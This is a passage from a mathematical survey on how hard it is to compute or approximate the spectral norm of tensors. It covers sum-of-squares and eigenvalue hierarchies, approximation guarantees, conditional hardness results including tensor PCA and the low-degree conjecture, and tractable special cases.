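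The clique tensors show a different weakness. Merging the last two indices in the array of the clique map E gives a matrix with one row for each edge of the graph. The rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so the matrix has norm 1 for every graph with at least one edge. The true norm is √(1 − 1/ω(G)), so the bound is close when the largest clique is big, but it gives no information about the clique number.

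### Sum-of-squares relaxations

The norm of a quadratic map B is the square root of the maximum of the quartic form q(x) = ‖B(x, x)‖² on the unit sphere. The spectral norm of a symmetric order-3 tensor T is the norm of the quadratic map x ↦ T(x, x, ·), because the array of this map is T itself. An upper bound for quartic forms on the sphere therefore gives an upper bound for both norms.

Suppose that for some number γ

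γ‖x‖⁴ − q(x) = a sum of squares of quadratic forms.

The right side is never negative, so q is at most γ on the unit sphere. The first relaxation finds the smallest γ for which such an identity exists. Let z be the list of all products x_i x_j with i ≤ j. A quartic form is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀGz for some symmetric matrix G without negative eigenvalues, called a Gram matrix of the form. Many symmetric matrices G give the same quartic form, since x₁² · x₂² and (x₁x₂)² are the same monomial but involve different entries of G. Finding one without negative eigenvalues is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard solvers can solve to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time.

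For x₁x₂x₃ the relaxation finds the exact norm. The map (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂) has three times the norm of the tensor, and with s_i = x_i² its squared length satisfies

(1/3)‖x‖⁴ − (s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃) = (1/6)[(s₁ − s₂)² + (s₁ − s₃)² + (s₂ − s₃)²].

The norm of the map is therefore at most 1/√3, and the norm of the tensor is at most 1/(3√3) ≈ 0.192. Anyone can check this proof by expanding the brackets.

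The relaxation is also exact for ‖x‖²x₁, where flattening was off by a factor of 3.46. The squared length of T(x, x, ·) is (8x₁²‖x‖² + ‖x‖⁴)/9, and subtracting this from ‖x‖⁴ leaves (8/9)‖x‖²(x₂² + … + x_n²), which is a sum of squares.

Sum-of-squares bounds are never worse than the flattening that merges the two input indices. If M is that flattened matrix and z̃ is the list of all n² products x_i x_j, then ‖x‖⁴ = z̃ᵀz̃ and ‖B(x, x)‖² = z̃ᵀMᵀMz̃. The difference

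‖M‖²‖x‖⁴ − ‖B(x, x)‖² = z̃ᵀ(‖M‖²I − MᵀM)z̃

comes from a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so it is a sum of squares with γ = ‖M‖². For a map with n inputs, the relaxation therefore overestimates the norm by at most √n.

#### Higher levels

If no identity exists for the γ we want, we can multiply by a power of ‖x‖² and try again. At level k the program minimizes γ subject to

γ‖x‖^(2k) − q(x)‖x‖^(2k−4) = a sum of squares of forms of degree k.

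Level 2 is the program above. On the sphere the extra factors equal 1, so every level gives a valid upper bound. The bounds never get worse as the level increases, because multiplying a sum of squares by ‖x‖² gives another sum of squares. The bounds converge to the true maximum.

A cycle of five vertices needs the next level. Its largest clique is a single edge, so the quartic clique form 2Σ x_i²x_j², summed over the edges, has maximum 1/2 on the sphere. Level 2 gives 1 − 1/√5 ≈ 0.553. At level 3, multiply the difference ½‖x‖⁴ − 2Σ x_i²x_j² by 2‖x‖². The product equals

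Σ x_i² (x_i² − x_{i−1}² − x_{i+1}² + x_{i−2}² + x_{i+2}²)² + 4 Σ x_i² x_{i+1}² x_{i+3}²,

where both sums run over the five vertices and the indices wrap around the cycle. Every term is a square, so level 3 proves the exact value. No fixed level can be exact for every graph unless P = NP, since it would then yield every clique number in polynomial time.

The cost grows quickly with the level. The Gram matrix at level k has one row for each monomial of degree k in n variables, and the program has one linear equation for each monomial of degree 2k:

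| Variables n | Level k | Rows of the Gram matrix | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 325 | 20,475 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,050 | 4.4 million |
| 25 | 3 | 2,925 | 593,775 |
| 100 | 3 | 171,700 | 1.6 billion |

#### Guarantees for the levels

Kun Fang and Hamza Fawzi proved in 2021 that, for forms of a fixed degree in n variables, the difference between the level-k relaxation and the true maximum is at most a constant times n²/k² times the gap between the form's largest and smallest values on the sphere. The bound is useful only once k exceeds some multiple of n. For 25 variables, level 25 would need a matrix with about 6 × 10¹³ rows.

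The other kind of guarantee bounds the ratio of the computed value to the true one. Vijay Bhattiprolu and co-authors proved in 2017 that, for a form of degree d, a relaxation of level q overestimates the largest absolute value by a factor of order at most (n/q)^(d/2 − 1), with a constant that depends on d. The running time is n raised to a power proportional to q. For cubic forms the factor is √(n/q), so halving it takes four times the level, which raises the running time to about its fourth power. For tensors without negative entries, Tang and colleagues credit the same group with polynomial-time bounds within a factor of order n^(1/4) for order 3.

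In practice, low levels of the sum-of-squares hierarchy often give much better bounds than these theorems guarantee. Hu and colleagues describe sum of squares as the only known tool for finding exact solutions, though its running time can be exponential.

### Hierarchies of eigenvalue computations

Semidefinite programs require a lot of computation at a few dozen variables. To handle larger forms, Lovitz and Johnston (2023), in *A hierarchy of eigencomputations for polynomial optimization on the sphere*, use a fixed Gram matrix instead of searching for a good one. Grouping indices in pairs turns the symmetric order-4 tensor of q into a matrix P and the tensor of ‖x‖⁴ into a matrix N. Their first bound is the smallest γ for which γN − P has no negative eigenvalue.

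The only unknown is γ, the largest number λ with Pψ = λNψ for some nonzero ψ. This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, so it doesn't require a semidefinite solver. At level k, multiplying both forms by ‖x‖^(2k−4) extends P and N to all monomials of degree k. The extended matrices are mostly zeros, so standard sparse eigenvalue software can handle them even when they are large.

Fixing the Gram matrix loses accuracy. For the map (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂), the sum-of-squares relaxation proves that the squared length is at most 1/3, but the first eigenvalue bound is 1/2. This gives 0.236 for the norm of x₁x₂x₃, the same as flattening, and level 3 brings no improvement. The methods compare as follows on this tensor:

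| Bound on the norm of x₁x₂x₃ | Direction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest slice | below | 0.167 |
| Shifted power iteration, in the limit | below | 0.192 |
| Sum of squares, level 2 | above | 0.192 |
| Eigenvalue hierarchy, levels 2 and 3 | above | 0.236 |
| Flattening | above | 0.236 |
| All slices | above | 0.289 |
| Frobenius norm | above | 0.408 |

Lovitz and Johnston prove that the error of their bounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. Blomenhofer and Laurent (2024), in *Moment-sos and spectral hierarchies for polynomial optimization on the sphere*, construct a quartic form in five variables for which the error shrinks no faster than 1/k². They leave open where the worst-case rate lies between these two. They also show that the eigenvalue bounds are never tighter than the sum-of-squares bounds at the same level. For generic polynomials, the sum-of-squares bound becomes exact at some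 finite level, but they prove that the eigenvalue hierarchy lacks this property.

One of Lovitz and Johnston's experiments suggests the slower rate. It uses the Motzkin form, which has degree 6 in three variables, is never negative but is not a sum of squares, and has minimum 0 on the sphere. Their bounds on this minimum are off by 0.0105 at level 20, 0.0047 at level 40, 0.0022 at level 80 and 0.0011 at level 160. Each doubling of the level roughly halves the error, which is consistent with a rate of 1/k. The sum-of-squares hierarchy finds the exact minimum in less than a second.

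The advantage of the eigenvalue method is the size of the forms it can handle. On a computer with 16 GB of memory, Lovitz and Johnston bounded random quartic forms with all coefficients nonzero:

| Method | Computation at each level | Largest number of variables |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | semidefinite program | 23 |
| Diagonally dominant sum of squares | linear program | 58 |
| Eigenvalue hierarchy | generalized eigenvalue problem | more than 90 |

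The diagonally dominant method uses only Gram matrices in which each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Its bounds need not converge. For a random quartic form in three variables, its first ten levels all gave the same bound, which was worse than the first-level bound from every other method tested. Lovitz and Johnston recommend the full sum-of-squares program whenever the form is small enough, which for a quartic means up to about 25 variables.

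Even with few variables, accurate bounds can take minutes to compute. For a random quartic form in six variables, the error of the eigenvalue bound was 0.338 at level 6, after a tenth of a second, and 0.065 at level 16, after almost four minutes. These errors were measured against the exact minimum, which was found by computing a sum-of-squares lower bound and a point on the sphere where the form equals that bound. The same method gives the exact spectral norm of any tensor for which the upper and lower bounds agree.

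Lovitz and Johnston also give a version for the spectral norm of nonsymmetric tensors. For an n×n×n tensor with Frobenius norm 1, they prove that the upper bound at level k exceeds the spectral norm by at most about 68(n − 1)/(k + 1). For n = 100, this guarantee improves on the Frobenius bound only above level 6,700, where the matrices are far too large to store. Lower levels may do much better than this worst-case guarantee, but Lovitz and Johnston's experiments cover only polynomials.

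### Guaranteed ratios for order 3

Power iteration comes with no guarantee of how close its value is to the norm. Other algorithms always find vectors whose value is at least a known fraction τ of the norm. For an n×n×n tensor, the proven fractions have improved only slightly since 2010:

| Algorithm | Guaranteed fraction of the norm | Practical? |
|---|---|---|
| He, Li and Zhang (2010) | 1/√n | yes |
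| So (2011) | order √(log n / n) | no |
| Random sampling | order √(log n / n), with high probability | yes |
| He, Hu, Jiang and Li (2023) | 0.3 · √(ln n / n) | yes |

All four are lower bounds. The largest slice achieves the first fraction. Its norm is at least ‖T‖/√n because ‖T‖² ≤ Σ ‖T_i‖², and its top singular vectors, together with a coordinate vector, give a triple whose value is that norm. Anthony Man-Cho So improved the fraction by a factor of order √(log n), but his method relies on the ellipsoid algorithm, which is too slow for practical use.

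*Approximating Tensor Norms via Sphere Covering* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple deterministic algorithm that reaches the same order. The algorithm uses a fixed list of unit vectors such that every unit vector has an inner product of at least τ with some member of the list. It computes the norm of the matrix M_h for each member h and keeps the largest. Let (u, v, w) be a triple that reaches the norm, with the signs chosen so that T(u, v, w) = ‖T‖. Then T(u, v, ·) = ‖T‖w. Some member h of the list has h · w ≥ τ, so the norm of M_h is at least T(u, v, h) = ‖T‖(h · w) ≥ τ‖T‖.

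The coordinate vectors and their negatives form such a list with τ = 1/√n, which again gives the slice algorithm. To get a larger τ, He and colleagues divide the n coordinates into about n/ln n blocks of about ln n coordinates each. Covering one block's unit sphere with the constant τ = 0.3 takes about 7.31^(ln n), or roughly n², vectors. Any unit vector has at least one block that holds at least about ln n/n of its squared length, so the list for that block contains a vector whose inner product with the unit vector is at least about 0.3√(ln n/n). The combined list for all blocks has on the order of n³ vectors. No list of polynomial size can achieve a better order than √(ln n/n), so a further improvement would need a different method.

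At realistic sizes, the constant 0.3 makes this guarantee weaker than the one for slices. The proven fraction 0.3√(ln n/n) exceeds 1/√n only when ln n is above 11.1, or n above about 67,000. The actual coverings are better than the theorem guarantees. For n = 15, He and colleagues computed τ = 0.433 for a list of 320 vectors, whereas their theorem gives 0.127 and the coordinate vectors give 0.258.

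A proven fraction also gives an upper bound. If an algorithm always returns a number L that is at least τ‖T‖, then ‖T‖ ≤ L/τ. Sphere covering therefore bounds the norm from above to within a factor of order √(n/log n), slightly better in theory than the √n of flattening. At n = 40, though, the proven τ gives an upper bound of 11L, which is 11 times the norm when L equals the norm, while flattening overestimates by a factor of at most 6.3. Random sampling gives an upper bound only with high probability, because its fraction holds only with high probability. The exact τ for a given list of vectors could replace the proven one, but computing it is NP-hard.

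Nothing published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have improved the guarantee of order √(log n/n) for arbitrary tensors. In 2026, Tang and colleagues still cite the result of He and colleagues as the best general guarantee. The newer algorithms they mention are for special ranges of dimensions and other tensor norms. Most of the evidence on whether an efficient method could do much better comes from random tensors.

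In experiments by He and colleagues, the algorithms typically did much better than these guarantees. For one family of order-3 tensors with n up to 40, the covering algorithm alone found 71% of the norm at n = 5 and 33% at n = 40. The alternating method, started from the vectors that covering found, reached the exact norm at every size. A semidefinite relaxation by Jiawang Nie and Li Wang also found the norm each time. At n = 40 it took 242 seconds, while covering followed by the alternating method took 548.

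Local improvement did not always reach the exact norm. He and colleagues also tested the combined method on random tensors of size n×10×10 whose norms they knew from the construction, 200 for each n from 5 to 50. It found the exact norm for 84.5% to 92% of the tensors, depending on n. In the worst case, at n = 40, it stopped at 48% of the norm.

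## How much better could an efficient algorithm be?

The best proven guarantees for efficient algorithms bound the spectral norm of an n×n×n tensor to within a factor of about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. At n = 768, √n is about 28. The clique reduction shows that no efficient algorithm computes the norm exactly unless P = NP, but an algorithm that always came within a factor of 2, or within 1%, would be almost as useful. Whether we can rule out such an algorithm depends on which hardness assumption we accept.

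### What P ≠ NP rules out

The tensor A_l from the clique reduction has norm at least 1 if the graph has a clique of size l, and at most 1 − 1/(2l(l − 1)) if it has none. Suppose an algorithm always returns a lower bound on the norm with a relative error of at most 1/(2l²). It returns at least 1 − 1/(2l²) if there is a clique and less than that otherwise, so it solves the clique problem.

Since l is at most the number of vertices, it is smaller than the tensor's input size N. Hillar and Lim therefore conclude that approximating the norm to within a relative error of about 1/(2N²) is NP-hard. This rules out an FPTAS unless P = NP, because an FPTAS with ε = 1/(2N²) would run in time polynomial in N.

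The same argument can't rule out an efficient algorithm with a fixed error such as 1%, because clique tensors are easy to approximate that well. The clique map E of a graph with v vertices has norm √(1 − 1/ω(G)), which is always below 1. An algorithm can check every set of 51 vertices in about v⁵¹ steps, which is polynomial in v. If one of the sets is a clique, spreading the input equally over it gives an output of length √(50/51) ≈ 0.9901, which is within 1% of the norm. If none is, checking the smaller sets finds the largest clique and therefore the exact norm. The same method works for any other fixed error, so the clique tensors have a PTAS, although it is too slow to run in practice.

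Proving that constant-factor approximation is hard therefore requires different tensors. Hu and colleagues point out that, for polynomials of a fixed degree, the known results rule out only fully polynomial-time approximation schemes.

### Constant factors and the exponential time hypothesis

Harrow and Montanaro (2010), in *Testing product states, quantum Merlin-Arthur games and tensor optimisation*, rule out efficient approximation within any constant factor, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. The assumption is the exponential time hypothesis of Impagliazzo and Paturi, which is that 3-SAT with m clauses takes time exponential in m. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a logical formula with three variables in each clause. P ≠ NP would still allow an algorithm that solves it in time 2^√m, for example.

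Harrow and Montanaro proved a hardness result for n×n×n tensors T with a flattening of norm at most 1. If, for any constants 0 < s < c < 1, a polynomial-time algorithm could tell tensors with ‖T‖ ≥ √c from those with ‖T‖ ≤ √s, then 3-SAT with m clauses could be solved in time exp(√m · polylog(m)), where polylog(m) is some power of log m. The exponential time hypothesis rules this out. Since c/s can be arbitrarily large, the hypothesis also rules out approximating ‖T‖ within any constant factor in polynomial time.

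Under the same hypothesis, distinguishing tensors of norm 1 from tensors of norm at most 1/√2 takes more than n^((log n)^(1−δ)) steps for every δ > 0, and no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the norm within a factor of 2^(√(log n)/polylog(log n)). This factor grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n.

The proof turns a formula into a tensor by way of quantum proofs:

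1. Scott Aaronson and co-authors designed a protocol in which about √m provers, up to logarithmic factors, each send a quantum state of about log m qubits to a verifier. The states must not be entangled with one another. If the formula is satisfiable, suitable states make the verifier accept with certainty. If it isn't, the verifier rejects any states with at least some fixed probability.
2. Harrow and Montanaro replace these provers with two. Each of the two sends all the states at once, and the verifier compares the two copies part by part to check that the parts are not entangled. If the closest unentangled state has squared overlap 1 − ε with the state sent, this check fails with probability at least 11ε/512, however many parts there are.
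3. The two messages are unit vectors a and b with n coordinates, where n is about 2^(√m · polylog(m)). For a fixed measurement, the probability of acceptance is the squared length of T(a, b, ·) for some order-3 tensor T. The best pair of messages therefore has acceptance probability ‖T‖².
4. The norm of T is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most some constant below 1 if it isn't. Repeating the protocol k times raises this constant to the k-th power, so the gap can be made as wide as needed.

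An ordinary computer can write down the tensor, so the reduction doesn't need a quantum computer. But the tensor has so many entries that writing it down takes more than polynomial time in m, the number of clauses in the formula. The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Harrow and Montanaro use complex vectors, but their result carries over to real tensors. The real part of T(u, v, w) is the multilinear form of a real 2n×2n×2n tensor applied to the real and imaginary parts of u, v and w. This real tensor has the same norm as T, because multiplying u by a complex number of absolute value 1 can make T(u, v, w) real and nonnegative.

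The result also covers polynomial maps. For a real tensor T, the quadratic map that sends (u, v) to T(u, v, ·) has norm ‖T‖/2, because ‖u‖‖v‖ is at most 1/2 when ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² = 1. The cubic form T(u, v, w) in 3n variables has maximum ‖T‖/(3√3). So, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the largest output of every quadratic map, or of every cubic form, to within a constant factor. *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications* (Barak et al., 2012) uses reductions to and from the tensor norm to prove similar hardness for the 2-to-4 norm of a matrix A, the largest value of (Σ (Ax)_i⁴)^(1/4) over unit vectors x.

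### Random tensors

These reductions produce specially constructed tensors. For tensors with random entries, the norm is easy to predict, but every known efficient method proves only an upper bound much larger than the norm.

Let A be an n×n×n tensor with independent standard Gaussian entries. For fixed unit vectors u and v, the n coordinates of A(u, v, ·) are also independent standard Gaussians, so this vector has length about √n, and the spectral norm of A is at least about √n. A standard comparison inequality for Gaussian variables shows that the spectral norm is at most 3√n on average, so it is of order √n. The flattening of A is an n×n² Gaussian matrix with norm about n + √n, so flattening overestimates the spectral norm by a factor of order √n.

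A better bound comes from arranging the same numbers differently. The squared norm of A is the maximum over unit vectors v and w of

Σ_i (vᵀA_i w)² = Σ q_jklm v_j w_k v_l w_m, with q_jklm = Σ_i a_ijk a_ilm.

The numbers q_jklm can fill an n²×n² matrix in different ways:

- Flattening uses the pairs (j, k) for the rows and (l, m) for the columns. This matrix has rank n, and its n nonzero eigenvalues are all about n².
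- The alternative is to use the pairs (j, l) for the rows and (k, m) for the columns. The squares of the entries still add up to about n⁵, but they are now spread over n² singular values instead of n, so a typical singular value is about n^(3/2).

One singular value of the second matrix is much larger, because q_jklm has mean n when j = l and k = m. This mean contributes exactly n for any unit vectors v and w, so we can subtract it from the matrix and add n back at the end. The remaining matrix has norm of order n^(3/2), up to logarithms, so the squared norm of A is at most n plus a term of that order. This proves an upper bound of order n^(3/4) on the norm of A, up to logarithms.

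With constants and logarithms dropped, the sizes for n = 768 are:

| Quantity for a Gaussian n×n×n tensor | Order | n = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | √n | 28 |
| Best known efficient upper bound | n^(3/4) | 146 |
| Flattening | n | 768 |
| Frobenius norm | n^(3/2) | 21,283 |

Sum-of-squares relaxations also reach n^(3/4), but there is strong evidence that they can't do much better. In *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Maxima of Random Tensors on the Sphere* (2016), Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and Lee prove that for random tensors of order q with ±1 entries, q levels of the hierarchy overestimate the maximum by a factor of about n^(q/4 − 1/2), and that this factor is the best possible up to lower-order terms. For order 3, this factor is n^(1/4), the ratio of n^(3/4) to √n.

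Much higher levels of the sum-of-squares hierarchy barely improve the bound. For Gaussian tensors of order k, *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) proves that relaxations of degree n^(Cε), for some constant C, can't certify bounds below n^(k/4 − ε). Since this degree grows with n, such relaxations already take more than polynomial time. These theorems apply only to sum-of-squares relaxations, so other efficient methods might still do better.

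### A direction hidden in noise

The gap between √n and n^(3/4) also appears in a statistical problem that Montanari and Richard introduced, called tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA). The data are a single tensor

Y = λ v⊗v⊗v + A,

where v is an unknown unit vector, v⊗v⊗v is the array with entries v_i v_j v_k, A is Gaussian noise and λ is the strength of the signal. The task is to find v, or at least to detect that Y is not pure noise.

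If λ = 4√n, detection is possible in principle. The norm of pure noise is at most about 3√n, while the value of Y at (v, v, v) is λ plus a random error of order 1. Computing the norm of Y would therefore show whether a signal is present, but nobody knows an efficient way to do so.

For a larger λ, the flattened data are enough to recover v. If M is the flattening of pure noise, MMᵀ equals n² times the identity matrix, up to an error of order n^(3/2). The hidden direction adds λ²vvᵀ, which exceeds this error once λ is larger than some multiple of n^(3/4). Hopkins, Shi and Steurer recover v at about this value of λ with a degree-4 sum-of-squares relaxation in *Tensor principal component analysis via sum-of-squares proofs* (2015). They also prove that relaxations of this degree fail when λ is below order n^(3/4)/(log n)^(1/4).

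An algorithm that certifies upper bounds on the spectral norm of random tensors could also test for a hidden direction. If its bound on pure noise were less than λ, a bound of λ or more would reveal the signal. An efficient algorithm that certified bounds well below n^(3/4) would therefore detect the signal in tensor PCA at strengths where all known efficient methods fail.

### From detection to approximation

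Tang and colleagues turn statistical problems of this kind into lower bounds on the approximation factor for worst-case tensors of dimension p. Suppose an unknown tensor is either 0 or has norm at least s, and an efficient algorithm can estimate it from the data with error at most r in the spectral norm, where r is much smaller than s. Suppose also that no efficient test can decide which case holds.

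Suppose an efficient algorithm always returns a lower certificate of at least ‖T‖/γ, and we apply it to the estimate. If the unknown tensor is 0, the estimate has norm at most r, so the algorithm returns at most r. Otherwise the estimate has norm at least s − r, so the algorithm returns at least (s − r)/γ. If γ were below s/(4r), this second bound would exceed 3r, and comparing the output with 2r would distinguish the two cases. No efficient test can distinguish them, so γ must be at least about s/(4r) for infinitely many p. The same reasoning applies to upper certificates and to algorithms that can err in both directions.

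Detecting a signal is normally no harder than estimating it, but Tang, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference*, found a problem in which detection seems to be harder. They attribute this to the spectral norm, which is NP-hard to compute even when the estimate of the signal is accurate.

Their example uses cumulant tensors, which are built from averages of products of coordinates. For data with mean 0, the order-3 cumulant tensor has the average of Y_i Y_j Y_k in position (i, j, k). For Gaussian data, all cumulant tensors of order 3 or higher are 0. The two cases are:

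- The samples are standard Gaussian vectors in p dimensions.
- Each sample also contains a small random multiple of a hidden vector with coordinates ±1. The multiplier is not Gaussian. A linear rescaling then makes the covariance matrix equal to the identity again, so variances and correlations don't give the hidden vector away.

In the second case the order-d cumulant tensor is s times the d-fold product of one unit vector, so its norm is s. For order 3 with p²/2 samples, the signal s is about p^(−1/4) and the error r is about p^(−1/2), up to constants and logarithms, so s/r is about p^(1/4).

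For general order d, Tang and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm of this kind can guarantee a factor smaller than order

p^(d/4 − 1/2) / (log p)^(9d/2).

The theorem covers deterministic polynomial-time algorithms whose guaranteed factor is itself efficient to compute, and it depends on a conjecture about the cumulant problem.

The logarithmic factor makes the bound vacuous at practical sizes. For order 3 and p = 768, p^(1/4) is 5.3 while (log p)^13.5 is about 10¹¹. Even ignoring constants, the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1 only for p above about 10¹³⁴. The large exponent comes from the signal strength that Tang and colleagues choose, which has (log p)⁹ in its denominator.

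### The conjecture and its counterexamples

Nobody can currently prove that the cumulant problem is hard for every efficient test, even assuming P ≠ NP. Tang and colleagues instead prove that a standard measure of how well polynomials in the data separate the two cases stays bounded as p grows, for polynomials of degree up to any constant times (log p)². It is an open question whether such a bound always rules out tests that compare the value of a polynomial of that degree with a threshold. Tang and colleagues conjecture that, for the cumulant problem, their bound rules out every polynomial-time test whose error probability tends to 0.

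The conjecture is, roughly, that low-degree polynomials are about as powerful as efficient algorithms on natural statistical problems. Samuel Hopkins stated it in general form in his 2018 thesis. As *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains, he required the problem to remain hard for polynomials and allowed a little noise, which replaces a small constant fraction of the entries with fresh random ones. The noise is meant to defeat algorithms that exploit exact algebraic relations, such as Gaussian elimination. He also required symmetry, so that, for example, relabelling the vertices of a random graph doesn't change its distribution.

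Both general forms of the conjecture have since turned out to be false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted the version in which failure at higher degrees implies longer running times. It constructs random graphs on n vertices that no polynomial up to a degree that is a power of n can detect, but that an algorithm can detect in time n^(O(log n)). This left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could also beat low-degree polynomials.

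*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) shows that an efficient algorithm can succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. In its graphs, each vertex has a hidden string of bits, and a random bilinear rule, computed modulo 2, determines from two vertices' strings whether an edge joins them. For any fixed r ≥ 3, any set of (log n)^(r−1) edges, up to a constant factor, is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so polynomials of that degree cannot distinguish these graphs from graphs with independent random edges.

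The strings nevertheless have structure, because they contain the values of low-degree polynomials in only about log n hidden bits. To detect this structure, Mao's test selects on the order of log n anchor vertices and √n other vertices. For each of the other vertices, it lists the products of small groups of that vertex's entries towards the anchors. In a purely random graph, these lists are almost certainly linearly independent modulo 2. In Mao's graphs they are dependent, even after a small constant fraction of the edges has been redrawn at random. The test takes time proportional to n², the size of the input.

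Mao extends the construction to symmetric tensors and to Gaussian data. With r = 4, polynomials of degree about (log n)³ fail on the extended version, and this degree is well above the (log p)² in the conjecture of Tang and colleagues. So even for symmetric problems with noise, showing that polynomials up to that degree fail is not enough to prove hardness.

Tang and colleagues cite both counterexamples as their reason for restricting their conjecture to the cumulant problem. Neither counterexample refutes this restricted conjecture, since the only structure in the cumulant problem's data is one random direction under Gaussian noise. Mao suggests that a corrected general conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that an efficient test can still detect after noise is added, but leaves open how to state this condition.

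### The same exponent from other assumptions

The p^(1/4) bound for order 3 can also be derived from tensor PCA instead of the cumulant problem. In tensor PCA, the data tensor Y is itself an estimate of λ v⊗v⊗v, and its error is the noise, which has spectral norm of order √p. If no efficient test detects signals much weaker than p^(3/4), the reduction rules out approximation factors much smaller than p^(3/4)/√p = p^(1/4).

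Tang and colleagues study the tensor cut norm, which takes its maximum over sets of indices instead of unit vectors, using a version of tensor PCA with a different vector for each index. They show that the same measure of how well low-degree polynomials separate the two cases stays bounded at λ = p^(d/4)/(log p)^B for every B > (d − 2)/2. The same calculation applies to the spectral norm, because the noise there also has spectral norm of order √p. For order 3, the loss is only slightly more than √(log p), which is about 2.6 at p = 768, but unknown constants still prevent any conclusion at that size. This argument also needs a conjecture that such a bound implies hardness, here for tensor PCA.

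The planted clique problem gives the same exponent without low-degree polynomials. The task is to decide whether a graph is random, with each edge present with probability 1/2, or also contains a clique on k randomly chosen vertices. Efficient algorithms are known only for k of order √n or more, and many hardness results assume that none exist for much smaller k.

Harrow and Montanaro describe an earlier reduction from this problem to tensor norms. For order 3, each pair of vertices gets the sign +1 if an edge joins them and −1 if not, and the tensor's entry for three different vertices is the product of their three signs. For a random graph, the tensor's norm is of order √n, up to logarithms. On a clique of size k all the entries are 1, so equal weights of 1/√k on its vertices give a value of about k^(3/2). An algorithm with approximation factor γ can detect the clique once k^(3/2) is larger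 than γ√n. If no efficient algorithm can detect cliques much smaller than √n, then an efficient algorithm must have γ at least n^(3/4)/√n = n^(1/4), up to smaller factors.

### The gap that remains

For arbitrary tensors of order d, the best efficient guarantees, from flattening and sphere covering, are of order p^(d/2 − 1) up to logarithms. The conditional lower bounds have half this exponent. With constants and logarithms dropped, the two compare as follows:

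| Order d | Lower bound on the factor | p = 768 | Best guaranteed factor | p = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p^(1/4) | 5.3 | p^(1/2) | 28 |
| 4 | p^(1/2) | 28 | p | 768 |
| 5 | p^(3/4) | 146 | p^(3/2) | 21,283 |

If the assumptions hold, an efficient algorithm for order 3 could improve on today's guarantees by a factor of at most about p^(1/4).

Tang and colleagues think the smaller exponent may be the true one. Efficient algorithms already reach it for tensors without negative entries, and sum-of-squares certificates reach it for random tensors. Neither result covers arbitrary tensors with entries of both signs.

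For other norms, their method can determine the best efficient approximation factor almost exactly. The k-sparse spectral norm of a p × p symmetric matrix M is the largest |uᵀMu| over unit vectors u with at most k nonzero coordinates. Assuming that planted cliques are hard to detect, Tang and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms with approximation factors much smaller than √(k/log(ep/k)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. A simple deterministic algorithm achieves √k. For tensors, closing the gap would take either a better algorithm for arbitrary signed tensors or a statistical problem with a larger difference between detection and estimation.

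## For which tensors is the spectral norm easy?

The hardness results apply to algorithms that must handle every tensor. Some families of tensors have structure that makes the norm easy to compute, such as one small dimension, few variables, or mutually orthogonal terms.

Real data rarely fit such a family exactly, but the triangle inequality lets us estimate the norm of a tensor that nearly fits. If T = T′ + E and T′ belongs to an easy family, then ‖T‖ differs from ‖T′‖ by at most ‖E‖. Any upper bound b on ‖E‖, such as its flattening bound, therefore places ‖T‖ within b of ‖T′‖, which is useful only if b is small compared with ‖T′‖.

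### Tensors with one short side

Hu and colleagues prove that, for fixed ℓ, an algorithm can compute the spectral norm of an ℓ×m×n tensor in time polynomial in m, n, the number of bits in the entries and the number of correct digits. The theorem covers the tensor of every quadratic map with ℓ outputs, however many inputs the map has.

The proof uses the fact that ‖T‖² is the maximum of Σ (yᵀT_i z)² over unit vectors y and z. To test whether ‖T‖² is at least α, Hu and colleagues write a system of equations in y, z, a vector u with ℓ coordinates and one more number t:

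- yᵀT_i z = t u_i for i = 1, …, ℓ
- ‖y‖² + ‖z‖² = 2t²
- ‖u‖² = αt²
- t² + ‖y‖² + ‖z‖² + ‖u‖² = 3 + α.

The first ℓ + 2 equations are homogeneous and quadratic, and the last one restricts the variables to a sphere. Substituting the second and third lines into the last gives (3 + α)t² = 3 + α, so t² = 1. Any solution then has ‖y‖² + ‖z‖² = 2, so ‖y‖‖z‖ ≤ 1. Since α = Σᵢ (yᵀT_i z)² ≤ ‖T‖²‖y‖²‖z‖², we get α ≤ ‖T‖².

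Conversely, the sum varies continuously over pairs of unit vectors, so it takes every value between its minimum and ‖T‖². A pair where the sum equals α gives a solution with t = 1. Bisection starting from a value that some pair reaches therefore finds ‖T‖².

An algorithm by Barvinok decides whether such a system has a solution. It takes p^(O(q²)) steps for p variables and q quadratic equations, which is polynomial in p when q is fixed. Here p = ℓ + m + n + 1 and q = ℓ + 2. For a 3×50×50 tensor, p is 104 and q is 5, so the algorithm would take 104²⁵ ≈ 10⁵⁰ steps even if the constant in the exponent were 1.

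Hu and colleagues therefore also give a method that runs in practice. It searches only over x, the vector with ℓ coordinates, because for fixed x the rest of the problem is the norm of the matrix x₁T₁ + … + x_ℓT_ℓ. They describe a unit vector by ℓ − 1 angles and try every combination of multiples of π/s. Every unit vector, or its negative, then has an inner product of at least

θ = 1 − π²(ℓ − 1)/(8s²)

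with some vector on the grid. As in the sphere covering of He and colleagues, the largest matrix norm on the grid is at least θ‖T‖, and dividing it by θ gives an upper bound.

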